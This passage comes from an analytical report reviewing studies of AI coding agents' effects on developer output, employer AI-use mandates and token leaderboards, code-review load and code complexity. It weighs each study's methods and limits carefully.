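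The researchers also ran a placebo test that treated October 6, 2025, as the rollout date. If adopters had already been pulling ahead of non-users that autumn, the test would have shown a gain before they had the tools. The estimated change was −1.1 percent, with an interval from −10.6 to 8.6 percent, so a long-standing difference in growth is an unlikely explanation. The test can't rule out something that affected adopters in January, such as the start of a project that required a lot of code and gave them a reason to try an agent.

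The choice of non-users may also have inflated the result. Engineers who took long leave or moved to a job with less coding in February had less opportunity to try an agent, so they were more likely to remain non-users. They would also have merged fewer pull requests, which would lower the number predicted for adopters and make the adopters' actual output look better. The placebo test would probably miss this, because everyone in the comparison was still merging code shortly before the rollout.

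Even if the 24 percent figure is accurate, it measures an increase in merged pull requests, not necessarily in useful software. Developers who divide their work into small changes score higher on this measure, and the researchers acknowledge that it may miss drawbacks such as more complicated code. They counted only pull requests on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's code-hosting service, so they undercounted the work of engineers who use other services.

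### Heavier use and higher output

A second analysis compared each engineer's weeks with one another. This avoided having to find suitable non-users and controlled for stable differences in skill, role and working style. Compared with weeks when they didn't use an agent, engineers merged 15.0 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used one on three days, and 50.1 percent more in weeks when they used one on five or more days.

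These figures are hard to interpret because the model did not account for hours worked. An engineer who takes two days of leave has less time both to use an agent and to write code. Heavy use may also coincide with easier tasks. The researchers therefore treat the result as an association, not as proof that more use caused more output.

They take some reassurance from *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), which did adjust for effort. It followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks in 2025 and covered Copilot in the code editor, not Copilot CLI. After adjustment for time spent in code editors and web browsers, engineers completed 40.5 percent more pull requests in their heaviest weeks of use than in weeks without Copilot, and 39.4 percent more in weeks of moderate use.

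Heilman and colleagues tested several other explanations. An engineer's Copilot use hardly predicted teammates' output, as it should have if heavy Copilot weeks were simply good weeks for the whole team. Using AI in Word, Excel and other office programs did not predict more pull requests either. Engineers also did not seem to be splitting the same work into smaller pieces, since the increase was largest for pull requests that changed seven or more files. Heilman and colleagues say their method cannot rule out that engineers both used Copilot more and finished more in weeks when the work happened to be easy or motivation was high.

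Their work also exposes a weakness in the analysis of command-line agents. They measured Copilot use mainly by counting interactions, because they considered the number of days with any use to be largely a proxy for days spent coding. The rollout study relied on days of use and did not adjust for coding time, so the 50.1 percent figure probably partly reflects differences in how many days a week people coded.

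A randomised experiment would settle more of this. Heilman and colleagues considered one impractical for Copilot because engineers already relied on it, and taking it away would disrupt their work. That objection is much weaker for a new tool. Microsoft could have given Copilot CLI to randomly chosen engineers first and compared their output with that of engineers still waiting. After opening access to everyone, Microsoft could also have checked whether the early users' colleagues started sooner than other engineers.

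The engineers most likely to try the tools did not have the largest increase in pull requests. At three days of use a week, the estimated increase was 21.3 percent for mid-level engineers and higher for junior engineers, who had been less likely to start. (The estimate differs from the 15.0 percent above because this model assumed the same effect for each additional day.) Senior managers also had larger increases. The increase was very large for people in their first year at Microsoft. The researchers treat that result with caution because new employees tend to produce more as they settle in, although the study excluded anyone who had worked there for less than six months when they first used a tool.

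### Copilot CLI and Claude Code

Among engineers who used only one of the tools, those with Copilot CLI merged 24.9 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used it, compared with 11.4 percent for those with Claude Code. The difference is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that Copilot CLI is the better agent, because engineers were not randomly assigned to the tools and may have used them for different kinds of work. The analysis also treated a week with one day of use the same as a week with five, so Copilot CLI would have looked better if its users simply used it on more days each week.

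The result surprised the researchers, because public comparisons in early 2026 generally favoured Claude Code for work with little supervision. They suggest that the two groups may have had different tasks, or that Copilot CLI may fit Microsoft's way of working better because Microsoft owns GitHub. Copilot CLI was also less popular than Claude Code inside the company, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses*.

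Microsoft has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells AI tools, encourages employees to use them and owns the company that makes Copilot CLI. The researchers disclose this and say they faced no explicit pressure, but that their position may have shaped their questions and interpretation. They also used GitHub Copilot to draft the paper and write the code behind all its results, though they take responsibility for both.

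Of the study's findings, this comparison most needs an independent check, because it favours the employer's product over a competitor's. By late May, Microsoft had reportedly begun cancelling most of its Claude Code licences and moving engineers to Copilot CLI (Angelo, 2026, *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem*). According to The Decoder, the official reason was consolidation around one tool, but sources also pointed to savings at the end of the financial year. Neither report links the decision to the study.

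### What the study leaves out about autonomy

The study measured whether engineers started and kept using an agent, and how many pull requests they merged. It did not measure their permission settings, so the results do not show that colleagues lead one another to give agents more autonomy.

A few survey comments suggest that some engineers supervised their agents loosely. One senior developer said that a coding task often took five to ten clarifying prompts, plus several more to deal with errors, and that each round took 10 to 15 minutes. The developer now used that time to review other people's work or attend meetings, but didn't say in the comment what the agent could do without approval in the meantime, or whether the habit came from a colleague.

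Merged pull requests don't show how carefully code was checked either, because a careful review and a quick approval both end in a merge. Michaela Greiler, who researches code review, warned in LeadDev of "code review surrender", in which engineers approve AI-written changes without examining them properly because there are too many. The Microsoft study did not measure how thoroughly anyone reviewed the additional code. Researchers would need weekly records of engineers' and their colleagues' permission settings to find out whether looser control spreads between colleagues, as first use appears to.

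## Employers' targets, mandates and usage rankings

The Microsoft researchers could not tell to what extent engineers were following colleagues rather than instructions. Pressure from management is common at other companies too. Since 2025, employers have encouraged or required developers to use AI and counted that use in performance reviews, and some workplaces have ranked staff by how much AI they consume. Many of these policies cover AI tools in general, including chatbots and coding assistants as well as agents. They set expectations for how much developers use the tools, but usually not for how closely developers supervise them.

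### Encouragement, requirements, reviews and rankings

The mildest pressure is encouragement. Fortune (2025) reported that Siminoff, who runs Amazon's home-security business Ring, had been encouraging employees to use AI at least once a day. Some executives also encourage spending. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on AI and was five to ten times as productive as a result. "Keep doing it," Bosworth said. "No limit." The productivity figure is his impression of one employee, not a measurement.

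Other employers require developers to use AI tools. *From Junior to Senior* (Feng, Yun and Wang, 2026) studied ten junior and ten senior engineers from a range of companies in the summer of 2025. Three said their employers required them to use particular tools, such as Cursor, regularly. Sixteen of the 20 said their companies actively incentivised AI use, and several described a "use AI now" push that management presented as already decided. Four recalled no clear policy. The study recruited participants through LinkedIn and referrals, so these counts don't show how common such policies are.

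Employers can also require AI use indirectly. Amazon engineers told the New York Times that AI was technically optional but necessary to meet their output goals, which affected their performance reviews, according to Jacobs in *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*. One said that a website feature that used to take a few weeks now often had to be ready in a few days. Amazon also has a target for more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI each week. The target gives managers a reason to press developers who don't, though it doesn't oblige any particular developer to use AI.

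Some employers count AI use itself in performance reviews. Shopify's chief executive told staff in 2025 that using AI was a "baseline expectation" and would be a factor in their reviews. Managers there also had to show that AI could not do a job better before they hired anyone. Microsoft told some managers the same year to consider AI use in reviews. By March 2026, managers at Meta and Shopify were rewarding heavy users and reprimanding people who used AI too little, according to Deccan Herald's *Tokenmaxxing*.

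Amazon officially did not count AI consumption figures in performance reviews, but an employee told the Financial Times that "managers are looking at it", according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. A developer who believes managers are looking has much the same reason to use AI as one whose employer requires it in writing.

Rankings show colleagues how much each person uses AI, usually by counting tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. At Meta, a dashboard called "Claudeonomics" ranked about 85,000 workers, who together used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Top users earned badges and titles such as "Cache Wizard", according to The Week's *Tokenmaxxing*. Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026) describes a Disney dashboard that ranked about 4,800 technology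 staff and showed goals and streaks of use. Amazon's ranking was called KiroRank, after Kiro, its AI development platform.

Employees built the AI usage rankings at Meta and Amazon, so the rankings were partly a form of peer pressure. But leaders at both companies were already pushing AI use, and an employee's rank mattered more if a manager might see it.

### How a target can reward waste

An agent uses tokens at every step of a task, so total token use gives a rough idea of how much work developers are handing to agents, as long as nobody is rewarded for it. Once the total affects developers' standing, they have a reason to raise it, and they can do so without doing anything useful. Roytburg connects this to Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

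A developer can meet a weekly-use target with one trivial request and gains nothing from a second. A usage ranking, however, has no upper limit, and each person who climbs it pushes others down, so a developer may have to use more every month just to keep the same position.

There is good evidence that some Amazon employees inflated their AI use. Employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were running needless tasks on MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating agents, to increase their token counts. Others admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the ranking, and one said this happened after management complained that they weren't using AI enough. The accounts are anonymous and don't show how many people cheated or what share of the tokens they wasted.

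Amazon closed KiroRank in May 2026, announcing that the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging employees to use AI. Several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. A spokesperson later described KiroRank as an informal tracker that "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake", according to the Miami Herald. Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

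Amazon did not give up on measuring use. In a memo to engineers, which it published on October 27, 2026, it called token counts, adoption rates and counts of code changes "deeply flawed". But it also wrote that usage had correlated well with the results that matter, and that engineers could consider the measures "with care and judgment" when thinking about their careers. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) points out that Amazon left open whether the measures count in formal reviews or promotions.

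The correlation is weaker evidence for these measures than it may seem, because busy teams may use more AI and deliver more simply because they have more to do. Microsoft's figures for heavy users had the same problem. Amazon gives managers more useful advice, which is to check whether heavy use is producing matching gains in teams around the 90th percentile of AI adoption, and to find out why teams around the 10th percentile are not using AI effectively. Amazon has also adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This should be harder to inflate with pointless tasks, but it doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked the code.

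### The Productivity Pressure Paradox

Pressure to produce more can also lead developers to use AI less. For *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 pairs of teammates at a large multinational software company that promoted AI heavily. The two developers in each pair had the same manager, job title, level, country and main programming language, but one used GitHub Copilot far more often. In April and May 2025, the frequent users used it on a median of 33 days and the others on a median of 5.5. The researchers interviewed the infrequent user in each pair first, then asked the frequent user how they had dealt with similar obstacles.

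The frequent users tended to treat Copilot as a collaborator, experiment with it and try again when it failed. The infrequent users more often saw it as a feature and gave up sooner. One infrequent user asked the agent to make similar changes to about 15 files, got compile errors and went back to a slower, methodical approach. A teammate who had also struggled with prompts learned to explain the goal and what they had already tried.

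Many developers said that management expected them to work faster because they had AI tools. This often meant tighter deadlines and less time to learn how to use the tools well, so developers fell back on familiar methods and did not achieve the expected gains. Miller and colleagues call this the Productivity Pressure Paradox. One developer described it as a "chicken or egg problem", because writing better prompts would save time, but learning to write them took time.

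The researchers recommend protected learning time and demonstrations based on a team's own work. On one team, a colleague showed how to use Copilot's agent mode to build a kind of interface component the team often needed. One developer called the demonstration very helpful, whereas another was overwhelmed by more than ten general AI training sessions in some weeks.

The interviews show that developers experienced this conflict, but comparing pairs of teammates is a poor way to test whether pressure reduces use. Teammates with the same manager face much the same deadlines, so deadlines alone can't explain why one used Copilot six times as often as the other. A better test would give randomly chosen teams time to learn and compare their later use and output with those of other teams. Miller and colleagues say their study can't support statistical claims about causes. They also counted only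 Copilot use, so someone who relied on another AI tool could appear to be an infrequent user.

The paradox is about whether developers use AI, not how closely they supervise it. A developer who responds to a deadline by writing the code by hand has given an agent no autonomy.

### Budgets, restrictions and refusals

By mid-2026, the cost of heavy use was pushing employers away from encouraging it. AI companies typically charge for a fixed allowance and bill extra use separately or offer it in a more expensive plan, so a ranking that rewards heavy use can become expensive. One Claude Code user ran up a bill of more than $150,000 in a month. Uber had spent its entire 2026 AI budget by the end of April, according to Mint's *Amazon warns engineers against 'tokenmaxxing'*. Uber's chief operating officer said the spending was getting "harder to justify" because the company could not show that using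 more tokens led to better features or more productive developers.

Microsoft introduced a token budget for each division in July 2026, Infobae reports. Employees can see their own spending, and a cheaper model is now the default. The company had already cancelled most of its Claude Code licences, a move that sources also linked to savings. Amazon, by contrast, told CNBC that it had not capped its employees' token use.

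A company can also restrict the choice of tool while encouraging AI use. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* reports that Amazon steered engineers towards its own product. Amazon continued to support the outside tools already in use but did not plan to add more. Tool restrictions and budgets affect which agent developers use and for how long, but they don't determine what the agent may do without approval. A developer can stay within a token budget and still use bypass mode.

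Security rules can limit autonomy directly. Seven engineers in the study by Feng and colleagues could use only tools their employers had approved, and six could not share confidential data with outside services. Three said their companies did not allow agentic AI at all, but two of them also listed Copilot as an agentic tool they used, so they may have meant a narrower ban.

Feng and colleagues conclude that company policies, including "use AI weekly" mandates, shape control before a developer writes the first prompt. The evidence is stronger for restrictions than for mandates. Banning agents rules out any autonomy, but developers could meet a weekly-use requirement while still approving every command by hand.

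Some developers resist regardless of the policy. One junior engineer told Feng and colleagues that an agent might speed up a task this time but not the next, because they needed to learn how to do it themselves. An infrequent Copilot user in the study by Miller and colleagues considered it "frankly dangerous" for anything beyond boilerplate, routine code that varies little between projects. Amazon's memo leaves some room for such judgements. If AI tools don't help with an engineer's work, the company wrote, "that is a finding, not a failing", though the engineer should still document the reasons and raise them with a manager.

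### Pressure to supervise agents less

Feng and colleagues also found some evidence that time pressure can lead developers to give an agent more autonomy. They gave the ten junior engineers 30 minutes to find three bugs in an unfamiliar web application using Cursor. The engineers could use Ask mode, in which the agent searches the code and answers questions, or Agent mode, in which it also makes changes. Two engineers who preferred Ask mode switched to Agent mode. Those two and two others said they would not have used AI if they'd had a lot more time.

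The researchers, not an employer, set the time limit, and there was no comparison group with more time. More autonomy didn't necessarily mean less checking. One of the two who switched fixed all three bugs, then went back to ask how the fixes worked and took notes. The other fixed none and afterwards thought they should have relied more on Agent mode.

In the study by Miller and colleagues, deadlines sent developers back to their old methods, while here a time limit pushed some junior engineers towards the agent. Each group may have turned to whichever method was faster for them. The junior engineers had Cursor open and were working in code they had never seen, so finding the bugs by hand would have been slow. For developers who know their own code well but still need to learn the tool, the old methods would be faster.

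Higher output targets could leave developers less time to check each change. Jacobs describes Amazon engineers facing tighter deadlines, with some teams having to deliver the same amount of code with half as many people. But many engineers were also spending more of their time reviewing AI-written code. Their accounts show pressure on review time, but not that they reviewed less thoroughly or that managers told them to.

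Token rankings could reward looser supervision even if nobody intends it. Deccan Herald quotes an estimate by Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI startup Mechanize, that one agent running continuously uses 700 million tokens a week. The columnist used only a few million during a period of heavy use, working with Claude Code for four or five hours a day. The two may have counted tokens differently, but the gap is so large that a developer who works closely with one agent is unlikely to outrank someone who leaves several running overnight. An agent waiting at a permission prompt uses no tokens, so every pause for approval lowers the count. In the earlier cost calculation, a high rank adds to the developer's private benefit from auto-approving a session without making the work more valuable to anyone else.

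The Amazon case shows why this could matter for safety. MeshClaw agents can trigger code deployments, which put new code into use, as well as sort email and interact with apps such as Slack. Running one on a needless task creates some risk for no benefit. It isn't clear from the employees' accounts whether they turned off permission prompts to climb the ranking. Amazon could check by comparing permission settings before and after it closed KiroRank, especially among employees who had been near the top.

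## Whether agents raise output and whether code review keeps up

Employers who set AI targets and developers who stop approving every command expect to get more done. This is the benefit *B* in the earlier calculation, and its size depends a good deal on how it is measured. An agent may shorten a task, increase the lines of code written or help a team release more software, but someone still has to check the result.

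### METR's trials of working speed

The best-known trial found that AI slowed developers down. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran it between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. Developers described each task in advance, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent, according to a later post by METR (2026). Yet the developers thought AI was speeding them up, as Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research*.

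The slowdown itself is now mostly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant who works on the code of the discussion site LessWrong wrote that the models had become strikingly more capable within months. The participant could accept having been slower in early 2025, but found a slowdown "much much harder to believe" by the time of writing. The gap between felt and measured speed stays relevant for longer, because a developer who auto-approves a session to save time usually has only an impression of how much time that saves. Developers in the trial had the impression that the tools sped them up, when the tools had slowed them down.

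METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so neither group's result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

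METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

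Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take 9 hours each and the other two take 2 hours each. AI cuts the total from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24 percent. If the developer leaves those two out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 10 percent.

Other problems arose after the random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

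METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. This is plausible, but it assumes that AI helps most with the tasks developers held back. Developers presumably have some idea of where AI helps them most, although the first trial is a reason not to take their expectations at face value. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates how much the missing tasks and people could affect the results. Under assumptions chosen to favour large gains, the estimated speedup rose from about 6 percent overall to 20 percent, which is not presented as a best guess.

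METR is considering several new study designs. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study would stop them from choosing tasks selectively, but those who refuse to give up AI would still decline to take part. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more of them.

### From code written to software released

Even large time savings on individual tasks may add little to what users receive. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to trace the extra code produced with AI tools from the first lines to published releases. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because some apparent non-adopters from the same year could have been using AI without leaving a trace.

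The study separates autocomplete from two kinds of agent. Interactive agents work while the developer follows along, and background agents work on a task independently and return a pull request. The table shows the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Background agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228.2% | 741.3% | 658.3% |
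| Files changed | 50.8% | 187.0% | 52.4% |
| Commits | 35.9% | 109.1% | 33.6% |
| Pull requests | 11.0% | 65.5% | 71.8% |
| Projects worked on | 13.6% | 25.5% | 13.8% |
| Releases | 10.2% | 20.3% | not estimated |

The paper's headline figures, a 180 percent rise in commits and a 30 percent rise in releases, come from adding up each row. But the autocomplete figures describe developers who adopted it in 2022 and the agent figures describe developers who adopted agents in 2025, so the study did not observe any one group making the whole gain. A third of the increase in releases comes from autocomplete. Of the three products with separate estimates for interactive use, only Claude Code had a clear effect on releases, at 29 percent. The estimates for GitHub Copilot's agent and Codex were close to zero.

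The percentages also give a small contributor as much weight as a prolific one. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55 percent, but their combined commits rise by only 11 percent. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active.

Developers may also try a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters made 23 percent more commits in the long run, compared with 109 percent more for adopters of interactive agents. Some of the 23 percent may be a real benefit of Docker, so busy periods probably explain only a modest part of the rise in commits among agent adopters.

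The release figures exclude most of the sample. The method measures change relative to a developer's earlier output, so it could not include developers who had published no release in the 11 weeks before adoption. If agents mainly help people publish something for the first time, these figures would not show that effect.

### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model. Software passes through stages, from lines of code to files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage combines what arrives from the one before with further effort, such as review or coordination. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* and the effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by the factor

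*G = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)*, where *ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*.

*θ* is the share of a small increase that gets through to the next stage, and *σ* measures how easily extra material can replace human effort. The autocomplete figures fit best with *θ* at about 0.75 and *σ* at about 0.25, which makes *ρ* −3. A *σ* this low means more code is of little use without more people to deal with it.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula to this increase gives a factor of 1.54 for files, close to the observed 1.51. Applying it four more times gives 1.09 for releases, compared with an observed 1.10. Demirer and colleagues chose the model's two parameters to match these same figures, so the close fit does not independently confirm the model.

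The model shows how tight such a bottleneck could be. If *A* grew without limit, *G* would approach 1.59, so even unlimited code would add only 59 percent to the number of files and about 9 percent to releases. Interactive agents do better than that because they also help with later stages, for instance by summarising changes for a pull request.

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) gives an example of work that more code can't replace. An online shop's software marks every closed order as "cancelled", and the owners want a separate status for orders that expired unpaid. An agent can quickly add it throughout the code, but someone still has to decide what happens when a payment arrives just after the deadline, and find out whether the finance team accepts that decision.

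The gains shrink again when measured by how much people use the new software. Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four online stores. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions also rose sharply, while new apps on Google Play recovered modestly from a long decline and additions to the desktop software site SourceForge did not speed up. Yet each month's new products together drew no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than before. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

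The new apps are not necessarily bad, because people have limited time for apps and a good one may take longer than three months to attract users. Demirer and colleagues cannot separate the effect of weak products from that of crowded stores. Their data also leave out software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses, where a productivity gain could be valuable without adding any downloads.

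### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows developers at one such company, a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses, starting before most of the developers used AI. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

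Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The increase was 2.31-fold when counting only merged pull requests and including months in which an engineer had none. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

A public target can encourage developers to split their work into smaller pieces, just as a token ranking can encourage them to run needless tasks. He and colleagues found little sign of splitting. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with 10 lines or fewer fell from 31 to 22 percent. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Some of the extra length may be wordier code, since agents tend to write more lines for the same job. The data don't show how much the added code accomplished.

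AI probably didn't cause the whole increase either. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI, at April 2026 rates of use, raised output about 46 percent above its earlier level. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. The 24 percent rise in merged pull requests at Microsoft falls within this wide range of estimates.

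Developers' output rose the longer they used AI, from about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months to almost double after nine. They may have learned to use the tools better, or the tools may have improved. Demirer and colleagues favour better tools as the explanation, because the gains of early Claude Code users first declined and then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. But they could not separate the two effects, since each new model arrived while developers were also using AI more. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

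If the models have improved, everyone has some reason to supervise them less. But if experienced users have become better at dividing up tasks and spotting mistakes, newcomers won't gain that skill by copying those users' permission settings.

The gain also varied with the age of the project. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 percent in projects the company had started since 2022. In older projects, the estimated gain was 12 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits METR's early finding of a slowdown among experienced developers working on established projects. The older projects also used older technology, so age may not be the cause.

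### How reviewers handled the extra code

The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. AI reviewers, which comment on pull requests automatically, took on much of the work.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the surge | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
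| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages don't account for the growth in volume. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 a year later. Human review also grew, but much more slowly. On the same scale, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

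The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Some of these approvals may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the doubling, with no rise in comments, is more likely due to less careful reading than to better code.

By April 2026, at least 52 percent of pull requests had both human and AI review, and at most 16 percent had neither. Whether this leaves the company better protected depends on how many faults the AI reviewers catch. The study doesn't measure that, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate such tools.

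Review also took longer for code written with AI. The company labels pull requests that it attributes to AI, and by the end of the study about 90 percent had the label. After adjusting for size, labelled pull requests took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the final decision than unlabelled ones by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9 percent more human comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. Labelled pull requests may involve harder tasks, so AI may not have caused the whole delay.

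Across the company, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took around 66 hours or more from first commit to merge in late 2025, and this figure fell in 2026. But among pull requests with a written human comment, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company-wide figure fell because more code skipped careful human review, partly through an automatic approval system that the company introduced.

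He and colleagues recommend that companies that set a target for output also set targets for how much code people review and how closely. They also advise deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. At this company, the only official target was the number of merged pull requests.

### What a steady revert rate can show

He and colleagues checked whether thinner review was letting a lot of bad code through by looking at how often pull requests merged, how often engineers reverted them and how often authors followed them with fixes. They found no sudden drop in quality.

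The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 percent, which they describe as essentially flat, but the share that had not merged rose from 9 to 15 percent. Reviewers may have rejected more, or developers may have abandoned more drafts because drafts took less effort to produce. The merge rate does not show how good the merged code was, because it also depends on how lenient reviewers are and how many drafts developers abandon.

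Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, are more informative. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly. If a large part of the new code had broken as soon as it went into use, engineers would have needed to undo much of it, so the figures are evidence against widespread obvious failures.

Reverts are much weaker evidence about faults that take longer to surface. To revert a change, someone has to notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. An undiscovered security hole doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does working code that nobody on the team understands. Code merged in April 2026 had hardly any time to fail before the study ended.

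The growth in total output also pulls the revert rate down. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised reverts per developer to 1.4 times their earlier level and all pull requests to 1.8 times, so developers were undoing more changes even though the revert rate fell. Bug fixes rose faster than either, to 2.6 times. Some may have fixed old bugs that nobody had had time for, and others may have fixed new ones. The company's issue tracker might have shown how many were of each kind, but the researchers had no access to it.

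Pull requests with the AI label were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. This means that developers seldom used AI to undo earlier changes, or that the company seldom labelled such changes as AI work. It does not show that engineers seldom had to undo changes written by AI.

He and colleagues also checked what pull request authors did in the week after a merge. After a pull request with the AI label, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. The researchers conclude that these authors were busier in general, not especially with repairs. The test is weak because it misses fixes by anyone else. Authors also opened a bug fix within a week of 45.5 percent of all pull requests, and many of those fixes probably had nothing to do with the earlier change.

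A better test would trace each production failure to the change that caused it. The company could then compare failure rates between changes that a person had reviewed and those that only an AI had reviewed. Because people probably choose to review the riskier changes, the company would need to assign some of the others to human review at random.

### Speed and complexity in open-source projects

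Code that doesn't fail can still become harder to work with. Agarwal and colleagues looked for this in open-source GitHub projects that had accepted at least ten pull requests from agents. They compared each project with similar ones that had not adopted agents. They also separated the 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from the 167 that already showed signs of an AI code editor such as Cursor.

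Agents sped up only the first group. In that group, commits rose by an average of 36 percent and lines added by 77 percent. In projects that already used an AI editor, the average changes were 4 and 1 percent, neither distinguishable from zero. Those projects had a brief burst of activity when they adopted the agent, but by the sixth month their output was lower than expected from the comparison projects. They were also larger and more popular, so their maintainers may have been less able to merge changes quickly.

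The code became more complicated in both groups. Agarwal and colleagues checked it with SonarQube, a program that examines code without running it. Its score for cognitive complexity rose by about 35 percent. This score increases with features that make code hard to follow, such as nested conditions. Its warnings about possible faults and poor practice rose by about 18 percent, although in the smaller group the increase could have been due to chance. The estimates account for the projects' growth in size.

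Agents may not be responsible for all of this. In projects that had used AI editors before agents, complexity was significantly higher than expected two months before the first pull request from an agent. The editors could have caused some of that, or the projects could have been entering a difficult phase of work. The evidence is stronger for projects new to AI, where both complexity and warnings rose clearly.

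The earlier study of Cursor by Hao He and colleagues, whose method Agarwal and colleagues followed, also found that the gain in speed was temporary but the increase in complexity lasted. Two studies with the same method can share weaknesses, but together they suggest a drawback that a company would miss if it counted only merges and reverts. Complex code makes later changes slower and harder to review. However, a higher complexity score doesn't necessarily mean more failures, and neither study shows how much trouble the complexity eventually caused.

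### Turning failures into automatic checks

Engineers have other ways to control quality besides reading every change. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents can keep working fast if engineers turn each recurring mistake into a permanent check. The evidence comes from a single project, in which one author, a software engineering professor, used coding agents over 12 weeks in 2026 to build a system that makes teaching materials accessible to people with disabilities. He kept 88 notes on decisions and failures, and the team compared them with the project's history.

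The project's 18,662 commits average more than 200 a day. No one could read code carefully at that rate, so the professor put much of his effort into the agents' working environment. When a kind of failure recurred, he looked for the missing rule behind it and had the agents build that rule into the project. Davis and colleagues call this governance conversion.

The system has to record which accessibility requirement is the reason for each change to a document. If an agent repeatedly leaves this record out, a reviewer could send back every faulty pull request, but would have to stay alert for the next one. The engineer could instead write a check that rejects any change without a record, which Davis and colleagues call a control, or redesign the program so that it cannot alter a document without creating a record, which they call architecture. Both work even when nobody is paying attention,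 so approval fatigue doesn't weaken them.

Such protection takes a lot of code. The project ended up with 420,000 lines of production code and 1.16 million lines of tests, checks, documentation and tools for the agents, almost three lines of support for each line of product. Agents can write most of this supporting code, which makes the approach far more practical than it would have been for a human team. But the agents therefore wrote many of the checks on their own work, and a mistake in a check can let bad code through.

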